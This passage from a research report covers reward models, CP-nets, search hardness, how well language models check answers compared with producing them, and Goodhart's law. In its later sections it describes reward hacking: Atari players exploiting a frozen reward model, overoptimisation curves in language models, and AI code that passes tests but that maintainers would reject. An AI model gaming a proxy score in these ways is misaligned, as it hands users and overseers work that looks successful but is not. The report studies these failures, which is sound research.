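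Such failures leave a difference between the score an AI was given and the score it appears to pursue, which alignment researchers call the *reward-result gap*. More exactly, it is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that a perfect observer would infer from the AI's behaviour. An observer who watched a program choose A in the ten-hour problem would conclude that its user valued A more than B and C together. But the user has no such preference, and the program chose A only because it searched badly.

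Training can produce this gap even with a perfectly accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, from its *reward variance*, which measures how far apart it scores the answers the policy is likely to give. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Reinforcement learning makes better-than-average answers more probable, and the narrower scores provide only a very weak signal of which answers those are.

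They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −⅓, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. Multiplying every score by a constant would help in the example above, but it would not help when a reward model spreads its scores widely over answers that the policy almost never gives. The lock is an extreme case because nearly every code the AI is likely to enter scores 0.

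To test this, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model's score in place of the user's real preferences. They then made a copy that ranked every answer in the same order but gave the answers scores that were closer together. A policy trained on the copy improved more slowly than policies trained on ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. For the first few rounds, training on an ordinary reward model could even work better than training on the true score, but the true score then stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. So the best score for training a particular system may differ from the best description of what its user wants.

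### When the best option is easier to find than to compare

How hard it is to choose also depends on how the AI represents the user's preferences. One common representation is a set of *soft constraints*, each of which scores a combination of a few features, as the points for pairs of activities do. Comparing two complete plans is easy, because the AI only has to add up the points for each. But *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) states that finding the best plan is NP-complete.

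Another form reverses it. People often express preferences without numbers and with conditions, such as "if we're having fish, I'd rather have white wine". Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, describe a way to record such statements. A *CP-net*, short for conditional preference network, has a table for each feature. The table shows which value the user prefers, depending on the values of certain other features and assuming that everything else stays the same. Their example for evening dress has three features:

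| Feature | Preference |
|---|---|
| Jacket | Black over white |
| Trousers | Black over white |
| Shirt | Red over white if the jacket and trousers match, white over red if they don't |

To find the best outfit, an AI chooses each feature after the ones it depends on. It picks a black jacket, then black trousers and then, because these match, a red shirt. With 40 yes-or-no features this would take 40 steps, although there are about 10¹² combinations. The method works for every *acyclic* CP-net, one in which no chain of dependencies leads back to its start.

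Comparing two arbitrary outfits is harder. A CP-net directly compares only outfits that differ in one feature, so to show that one outfit is better than another, the AI has to find a chain of single changes that each improve the outfit. Suppose the first outfit is a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the second is a black jacket, black trousers and a white shirt. Changing the shirt first or last would make the outfit worse, because the jacket and trousers would match, and the user prefers a red shirt when they do. But the AI can change the jacket first, then the shirt while the jacket and trousers differ, and then the trousers. Each change is an improvement, so the second outfit is better.

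Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007), in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, note that in some acyclic CP-nets the chain between two outcomes is exponentially long in the number of features. Comparing two outcomes is NP-hard even for acyclic CP-nets. For CP-nets in general, Goldsmith and colleagues prove that the comparison is PSPACE-complete by translating planning problems into preferences. An action becomes a preference for changing a feature under certain conditions, and a plan becomes a chain of improvements.

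Finding the best outcome is easy only under favourable conditions. In a cyclic CP-net, finding the best outcome is NP-hard, and there may not be one. Cyclic preferences can be quite ordinary. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and whose choice between meat and fish depends on the wine. An AI can't settle either choice before the other.

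The favourite outcome may also be impossible. Suppose the shop can't supply a black jacket and black trousers together. Two of the available outfits are then unbeaten. One has a black jacket with white trousers and the other has a white jacket with black trousers, both with a white shirt. The CP-net doesn't rank either above the other, so even a complete and accurate record of the user's statements doesn't determine the choice. *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (Ahmed and Mouhoub, 2021) suggests asking the user which features matter more. If the jacket matters more than the trousers, the outfit with the black jacket wins.

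Domshlak and colleagues instead convert an acyclic CP-net into soft constraints, which makes any two outcomes quick to compare. The conversion keeps every preference the user expressed but also ranks outcomes the user never compared. An AI using it would confidently choose one of the two outfits, even though nothing the user had said favored either.

### Settling for less than the best

A user may not need the best plan. In the ten-hour problem, a simple calculation shows that a plan worth 48 is close to the best possible. If activities could be cut short, the best plan would be all of A and 4 hours of B, worth 30 + 19.2 = 49.2. Allowing this can't lower the best value, so no plan made of whole activities is worth more than 49.2, and 48 is at least 97.5% of the best. For knapsack problems of any size, polynomial-time methods can find a plan within any chosen percentage of the best, such as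 1%.

People do well by this standard too. In Murawski and Bossaerts's study, participants' selections were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. Participants came closest to the maximum value on the puzzles they solved least often. If an AI planned a user's free time this well, the user would have little reason to complain.

Other problems don't allow this. A random assignment of true and false satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average, because a clause fails only when all three of its terms are false. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing any better fraction is NP-hard, even for formulas that can be satisfied completely. Khot's *Hardness of Approximation* (2014) surveys this field and the role of his Unique Games Conjecture, under which satisfying even 1% of the constraints in some problems is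 NP-hard.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, raised the worry that satisfying human values might be a problem of this kind. Commenters replied that nothing suggests it is. They added that hardness results describe the worst cases, and nobody chose human values to be difficult.

One commenter added that real physics is local, meaning that things mostly affect what is near them, which gives an AI structure to exploit that an abstract graph lacks. Someone replied that local parts still interact, as in the problem of finding the shortest route through many towns. Both have a point, because structure can make a good answer easy to find even when the best one is hard to find. Finding the exact shortest route is NP-hard even on a flat map, but the geometry makes it possible to get within any chosen percentage of the shortest in polynomial time. This is impossible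 for arbitrary tables of distances unless P = NP.

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually *satisfice*. They set a score that would be good enough and take the first option that reaches it, rather than looking for the best one. The AI then only has to find an action with u(o(a)) ≥ t, where t is the user's target. In the ten-hour problem, the simple rule reaches a target of 30, but only B and C reach 45. Satisficing therefore helps more when good enough options are more common. It doesn't help with the lock, where every target above 0 requires the right code.

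The knapsack experiment fits Simon's account poorly. Someone who stops once they reach a target should still be improving their solution just before they stop, but Murawski and Bossaerts found that most of the search time brought no further gain. If the participants had set targets too high to reach, they should have used all four minutes, but they did so in only 12 of 320 attempts. Perhaps they kept looking because they couldn't tell whether anything better existed.

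### Stronger search

The Riemann hypothesis shows that an exact criterion can go unmet for a long time and then suddenly be met. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The conjecture matters because these zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. It was precise from the beginning, and mathematicians agreed on what would count as a proof, but nobody found one for 167 years.

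Mathematicians had known since 1859 exactly what they wanted, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but that didn't tell them how to find one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that was found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

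AI systems may therefore overcome much of the difficulty of using a score to choose good actions. P ≠ NP wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't rule out finding the answer to any particular instance of a problem. AI systems can also learn approximate value functions from experience, as chess and Go programs do. But even a more capable AI can't deduce the lock's random code, though it might think of asking the owner for it.

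### What an exact score would fix

An AI with an exact score would have no false positives when judging outcomes. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, even if its scores barely differ, because only the order of the scores matters. If 1% of a model's answers are excellent, 100 answers will include at least one excellent answer 63% of the time, and 500 will include one more than 99% of the time. An AI with an exact score would always pick an excellent answer if there was one. Extra answers could never make the result worse, whereas with an imperfect reward model they can, because it sometimes gives a bad answer the highest score.

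Poor search with an exact score is also a milder problem than good search with a wrong one. The program that chose A gave its user a plan worth 30 instead of 48, but the plan really was worth 30. If another program later proposed B and C, the user could see at once from the score that the new plan was better.

An exact score would cover how the AI gets a result as well as the result itself. An AI could open the lock by drilling through it or by threatening the owner, and both would count as successes if the score were based only on whether the lock was open. The user's real score would also depend on the ruined lock or the frightened owner.

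The AI could also score outcomes before they happen. A personal assistant could predict the consequences of sending a terrible email and score those, so it wouldn't have to send the email to learn that its user disapproved. This protects the user only to the extent that the AI's predictions are accurate. If the assistant expects the recipient to laugh at a joke that will offend them, u correctly gives the predicted laughter a high score, and the assistant sends the email.

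## Do language models judge answers better than they produce them?

Most of what language models write has no exact score, so developers often use a language model to check it, sometimes the same one that wrote it. On many tasks, language models judge answers better than they produce them. But the advantage is often small when a model judges its own answers, and some models have none.

### Two ways to measure the gap

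How often a model answers correctly can't be compared directly with how often it judges answers correctly, because guessing helps much more with judging. A model that correctly names the years of 50 out of 100 battles must know about half the dates, but judging 50 out of 100 proposed dates correctly is no better than tossing a coin.

Researchers therefore often report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers the verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 50%, whatever the mix of correct and wrong answers.

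Another method measures how much a model's judgments improve its accuracy. The model writes many answers, judges each one and discards those it considers wrong. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the answers it keeps and the full set. If 50 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 45 right and 15 wrong. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Choosing by coin flip would keep about 25 right and 25 wrong, leaving accuracy at about 50%.

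The two methods can give different results, because a model that judges less accurately than it answers can still use its judgments to filter out wrong answers. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers are right and the model accepts the same percentages of right and wrong answers as before. It keeps 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so accuracy among the answers it keeps rises to about 96%. But only 88 of its 100 verdicts are correct, compared with 90 of its answers.

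### Filtering a model's own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the gain from filtering in seven series of models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once, for example by reasoning about it and scoring it from 1 to 10.

The smallest models gained nothing from nearly every method of judging on school mathematics, even though they got some answers right. In a later comparison, one of them, Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters, gained 3.4 percentage points when the researchers used the probability it gave to the word "Correct" as its verdict, but less than one point when it reasoned in writing.

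Larger models make fewer mistakes, so they have less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also divided each gain by the distance to a perfect score. Going from 90% to 95% closes half the distance, while going from 50% to 55% closes only a tenth. For the more reliable judging methods, this relative gain rose steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model.

Song and colleagues also tested models on 288 four-by-four sudokus. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 9% of them, and filtering its answers raised this to 26%. Smaller models in the same series solved about 2% or less and gained essentially nothing from filtering, even though a grid is simple to check. The researchers suggest that small models have seen many checked mathematics answers in their training text but few checked sudokus, and can't work out how to check one themselves.

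On 3,610 trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point from judging answers, even though the largest answered only 41% correctly and had plenty of room to improve. The researchers suggest that judging adds little because a model either learned the fact or didn't.

When models were trained on the answers that survived filtering and the process was repeated, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. A shrinking gap can also accompany better answers. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They then used the last answer to guide all three models' training. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points, while the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

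### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

How well a model judges answers depends on which model wrote them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 sets of questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answer.

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which is much better at mathematics. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap wasn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. In the examples the researchers examined, weak models often contradicted themselves. A strong model that overlooked a case early on would reason consistently from there, so its solution looked sound.

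This limits how much filtering can help a strong generator. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers from both models. Filtering might then raise the weaker model's accuracy from 40% to about 66%, but the stronger model's only from 80% to about 82%. In one of the actual tests, on fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut the lead of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model over a 9-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5.

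Models that were better at solving problems were usually also better at judging solutions, but on hard problems the extra solving ability helped little. In hard mathematics, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the candidate. On hard problems their own answer was often wrong, so they rejected correct solutions.

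### Grading hard mathematics

Those studies mostly used questions with short final answers. A proof is harder to judge, because every step has to hold. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, and found 58% of the steps correct.

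The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 87%, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 54%, barely better than chance. The weaker verifiers scored poorly because they accepted almost every step.

Each of the three models that wrote the solutions also graded its own. On most problems, each model's verdicts were correct more often than its steps were, and Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. But a model that approved every step would be right as often as its steps were, so the result shows that the models could spot some of their own mistakes, not that they graded reliably.

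Models checked proofs better when they had more time to think. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 out of 100 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, on a measure that combines the shares of correct steps accepted and wrong steps rejected. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick attempts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B, because a verifier has to follow a proof carefully from one step to the next, and repeated quick readings are no substitute for that.

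People still had an edge over language models at grading proofs in October 2026. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published that month, tested 20 models on 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs, made by planting errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each proof was graded from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. No model agreed with the experts that well.

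Ospanov and colleagues improved the models' grading by turning it into a checking task. A model first writes a case for each of the eight possible grades, then judges how fair each case is, spending more effort on the promising ones. This method's agreement with the experts was 26% higher than that of the best earlier grading method.

Price also limits the use of models as judges. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to check proofs at scale with cheaper models. The researchers gave up because the cheaper models were either too inaccurate or favoured the work of certain other models, and the frontier models that judged well cost too much.

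### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

To find out where the gap for facts comes from, Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text contained statements but no questions. As training went on, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right, given either the correct cure or a wrong one.

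All eight models learned to judge whether an answer was correct before they learned to recall it. For a while, they could reliably tell whether Hoibalbali was the cure but could rarely name it themselves. Most models closed this gap with further training, but the smallest Phi-4 model never did. The usual measure of training progress, how well a model predicts its training text, improved smoothly throughout, so it didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

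When the researchers later trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' recall collapsed, while their ability to judge declined slowly and then levelled off.

They also tried replacing a fact. A model that had learned one cure was then given only statements naming a different one. It gave the new cure when asked for the answer, but accepted both when asked to judge. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old cure was wrong. Real news has the same omission, since an article about a new prime minister rarely lists the older statements that are now false.

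Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in two leading model families of early 2026, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, when they asked about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models recalled and judged answers well for recent, widely reported facts and badly for obscure ones. For facts in between, they judged answers better than they recalled them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

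That makes its balanced accuracy 84%. Correcting for guesses, as Scott's π does, lowers this to 68%, so the real advantage over recall is closer to 18 points than 34. Checking is still useful when two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about each claim separately, it will confirm only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Giving the models more time to reason didn't close the gap.

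### Evidence of weak judges

In 2023, Peter West and colleagues argued almost the reverse in *The Generative AI Paradox*, which compared models with people on text and images. The models often matched or beat people at producing content, but did worse than people at choosing the right option and at answering questions about content, including content the models had just produced.

This is compatible with the other findings, because West and colleagues compared models with people, not each model's judging with its own producing. Suppose people produce good answers 60% of the time and judge answers correctly 95% of the time, while a model's rates are 70% and 85%. The model is better than people at producing answers and worse at judging them, but it still judges more accurately than it produces.

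Also in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their own reasoning without outside feedback. The answers often got no better, and sometimes got worse. But correcting an answer requires both noticing the error and repairing it, and the final answer alone doesn't show which ability was missing.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured producing and judging answers separately in ten AI agents that do computing tasks by typing commands. They recreated each agent's first complete solution on a fresh machine, ran the official tests on it and compared the result with that of the agent's own checks. The table gives percentages for four of the ten agents.

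| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions caught | Approved solutions that were correct | Caught errors repaired | Final solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 63 | 54 | 55 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 78 |

The agents almost always checked their work, and they could run programs as well as reread it. Even so, GPT-5.5 missed half of its wrong solutions. Its approval was still some evidence that a solution was correct, since 64% of the solutions it approved were correct, compared with 49% of all its first solutions. The small Qwen model caught a larger share of its errors, as one would expect if weaker models make more obvious mistakes. But most of the solutions it approved were wrong, because so few of its solutions were correct to begin with.

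GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got much of their final accuracy from fixing the errors they caught, which the small model rarely did. The percentages are approximate because Luo and colleagues used other language models to label whether each check had found an error. On 20 cases that people had also reviewed, those labels were fully correct 77% to 87% of the time.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Lu and colleagues found that filtering helped more with sudoku and logical formulas than with multiplying tables of numbers. There is a shortcut for checking such a product, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier multiplies both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two sides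 will differ at least half the time, and a few repetitions make a mistake very unlikely to go undetected. A language model that doesn't use this method has to redo the multiplication, so checking may be no easier than solving for the model, even though it is easier for a computer program.

How well a model judges answers depends as much on the wrong answers it is shown as on the task. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain place in the American music chart in a certain week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later.

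Song and colleagues found no gain on trivia, while Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap for facts, probably because the wrong answers came from different sources. In the trivia test, each model judged its own answers, so it had already found every wrong answer plausible enough to write. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. A model that has only partly learned a basketball score may easily reject a wrong score from someone else but accept one it produced itself.

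*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers and how easy each error is to miss, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A model that would accept half of another model's errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

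Models that misread an image usually misread it again even when their first answer was hidden. When they answered the same question from scratch, they repeated the original error or made a compatible one 79% of the time.

Related models can also share errors. Lu and colleagues found that filtering helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the verifier came from a different series of models. Models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike. Training in step-by-step reasoning made models much better at solving problems and at judging answers from other series, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

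One reason may be that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model has checked its answer this way, it has already missed any error that remains. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a similar problem when one model both writes and grades proofs. A flawed proof can look correct to the grader after the writer has revised it several times in response to the grader's comments.

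Besides using a different verifier, another remedy is to ask a narrower question. If a model says an abnormality is in the left lung and then, on a second attempt, says the right, Jin and colleagues have a fresh copy of the model look only for the feature that separates the two answers, without being told either answer. They withdraw the model's approval of the first answer if this observation doesn't support it. Across all six models, the procedure withdrew 2,809 approvals of wrong answers and 1,064 of correct ones.

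## What happens when an AI is trained to pass the check?

If a program can check answers cheaply, developers can train a language model on an endless supply of problems that nobody has had to solve. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 programs that supply such problems, including sudokus and the search for a path that visits every vertex of a graph. Training on sudokus works as follows:

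1. A program creates a complete grid at random and blanks out some of the cells.
2. The model writes several solutions.
3. The verifier tests each solution against the rules of sudoku and gives it a reward. It doesn't compare the solution with a stored answer, so it accepts any valid grid if the puzzle has more than one.
4. The training program makes the choices behind the better attempts more probable.
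5. Once the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the hardest current level, the program adds a harder one.

The fifth step keeps the rewards informative, because the model learns nothing from a puzzle if all its attempts get the same reward.

Other problems work the same way. For example, a program can write down a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate, so the program never has to integrate anything itself.

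Zeng and colleagues tried this on a small model that had stopped improving on its earlier training problems. The model's scores rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points on six tests of mathematics, programming and logic. Further training on the earlier problems added only 0.5 points, despite using more than three times as much computing.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei drew a general rule from such cases in July 2025. The "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states that the ease of training an AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

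- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not only pass or fail them.

Sudoku has at least the first four. Wei's example of a task without them is inventing a healthy diet. "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a moment to propose but years to test. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the AI must be able to start again after a failure. An AI can retry a sudoku thousands of times, but a company can launch a product only once.

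Developers can make some tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of tests before training. This preparation is most of the work, and each check then takes almost no effort.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Benchmark results therefore cover few hard-to-verify tasks, and can't show how much more slowly AI improves at them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* has the same limitation. It reports faster progress since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but bases this mostly on tests of programming and mathematics.

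### The same code under two standards

A better test applies different checks to the same work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this for software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, each with automated tests for a proposed fix. Four people who maintain three of the programs involved reviewed 296 fixes by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

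Reviewers can be inconsistent, so the maintainers also judged 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. They approved 68%, which METR treated as a perfect score. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Some of the code was messy, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem.

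Developers had already screened these tests, but mainly for the opposite error. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and flagged 61% because the tasks' tests could reject valid solutions.

The 24-point difference is weak evidence for verifier's law, because maintainers want a fix to be good code as well as pass the tests, and METR counted every fix that failed the tests as one they would refuse. The law's real prediction is that test scores will rise faster than maintainers' approval, because developers can train a model on tests much more easily than on maintainers' opinions. Test scores did rise faster, by 9.6 points a year, but METR calls this only suggestive. That difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release. The newest model dates from 2025,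 and none of the models could revise a fix after hearing an objection, as a human programmer would.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sees a much larger effect. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, concerns software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimates that AI can complete such tasks half the time when they would take a skilled person about 20 times as long as the longest tasks it can manage in METR's standard collection.

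Greenblatt gives training only part of the credit. An AI that can check its own work can write tests, fix what fails and repeat this for days, so a bad early decision does little damage. Greenblatt thinks this matters more than whether developers can check the task during training. One commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* added a third reason, that such tasks are easy to split up and delegate. The 20-fold figure is one researcher's estimate, based partly on private experiments. If it is roughly right, easy checking helps a great deal, but verifier's law explains only part of why.

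### When one candidate in a hundred is right

So far this report has mostly assumed that the check is reliable. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts every right candidate but also 5% of the wrong ones, and that only 1% of the generator's candidates are right. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted candidates are right, even though 95% of the verifier's judgments are correct. If it accepted only 0.1% of the wrong candidates, about 10 would get through, and about 91% of the accepted candidates would be right.

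Real false-positive rates vary even more widely. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested verifiers for AI systems that operate a computer and reports rates of at least 45% and 22% for two earlier verifiers and close to zero for a new one.

Sampling until the verifier accepts something doesn't improve the share. Each new candidate has the same 1% chance of being right and accepted, and the same 4.95% chance of being wrong and accepted, no matter how many the verifier has already rejected. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts at one task, when the system picks at random among the accepted candidates:

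(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

In this formula, a is the chance that a candidate is right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0595. One attempt gives a right answer 1% of the time, 10 attempts give one 7.7% of the time, and 100 attempts 16.8%. A million attempts still give 16.8%, because the second factor can't exceed 1 and a/s doesn't depend on N.

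Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, at a time when many researchers hoped that repeated sampling would let weak models match strong ones. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a standard set of tests, and then used a much larger set to find which of those were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

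They also found that when a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if attempts were free. This is because tasks still unsolved after many attempts tend to be hard. If only 0.1% of candidates for a hard task are right, the verifier with a 5% false-positive rate accepts about 50 wrong candidates for every right one. When a false positive did much more harm than a right answer did good, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

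Rejecting correct solutions does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If a proof checker never accepts a bad proof but rejects half of the good ones, the generator only needs about twice as many attempts.

Iyengar later repeated part of this work with 17 models. Wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests 1.5% of the time, while those from GPT-4o passed 31% of the time. This is compatible with the finding that weak models' accepted programs are less trustworthy, because 1.5% and 31% are shares of each model's wrong programs, not of its accepted ones. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Out of 100 programs from each, the tests accept 10 right and about 1.4 wrong ones from the weak model, and 90 right and about 3 wrong ones from the strong model. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted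 programs are still more reliable.

Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight language models. Replacing one judge's verdict with the majority of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, where the judges' errors were less alike, the same change lowered that share by a quarter.

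### Goodhart's law

The false-positive arithmetic assumes that the candidates being checked are typical. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate breaks that assumption, because it favors answers whose scores are mistakenly high. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is nonsense that a reward model scores above everything else. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers will get nonsense about 1% of the time, but with 5,000 answers they will almost always get it.

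This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several forms of it. In the mildest, the score equals true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, half of a candidate's lead in score reflects higher quality, on average. Choosing candidates with higher scores then still improves true quality, but by less than the scores rise. True quality falls only if the errors follow some other pattern, as with the high-scoring nonsense.

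*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports such a fall in a search for short arithmetic programs that reproduce eight given results. One verifier ran each program, while the other had learned to predict success from surface features, such as which operations were adjacent. A randomly chosen program got 8% of the results right. Picking the best of 2,048 programs by running them raised this to 83%. When the learned verifier picked instead, the figure peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 10% at 2,048, although the verifier's score kept rising. The programs had not been trained to fool the verifier. In a second experiment, with a much larger range of possible programs, true quality levelled off instead of falling.

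### Atari games and overoptimisation curves

Training goes further than selection because it changes which candidates the generator produces. Christiano and colleagues had warned that a policy can exploit a reward model that no longer receives new judgments. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) showed how severe this exploitation can be in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They took reward models from successful training runs on nine Atari games, stopped updating them, and trained new players from scratch using the models' scores as the reward.

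In three of the games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new players found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. The learned score rose sharply while the real game score plummeted. The original runs had used the same method without lasting trouble because new comparisons kept arriving. Once a player began to exploit an error, the exploit appeared in the clips, was judged poorly, and stopped earning a high learned score. Most of the judgments came from a program that had access to the real game score and so could catch such behaviour more easily than a person could.

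Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large reward model stood in for the human and its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons, then optimised answers against the smaller models. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed the curve

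R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the gain from choosing better answers, and the second is the growing cost of the reward model's errors. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At 60,000 answers it has lost a third of its peak value. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

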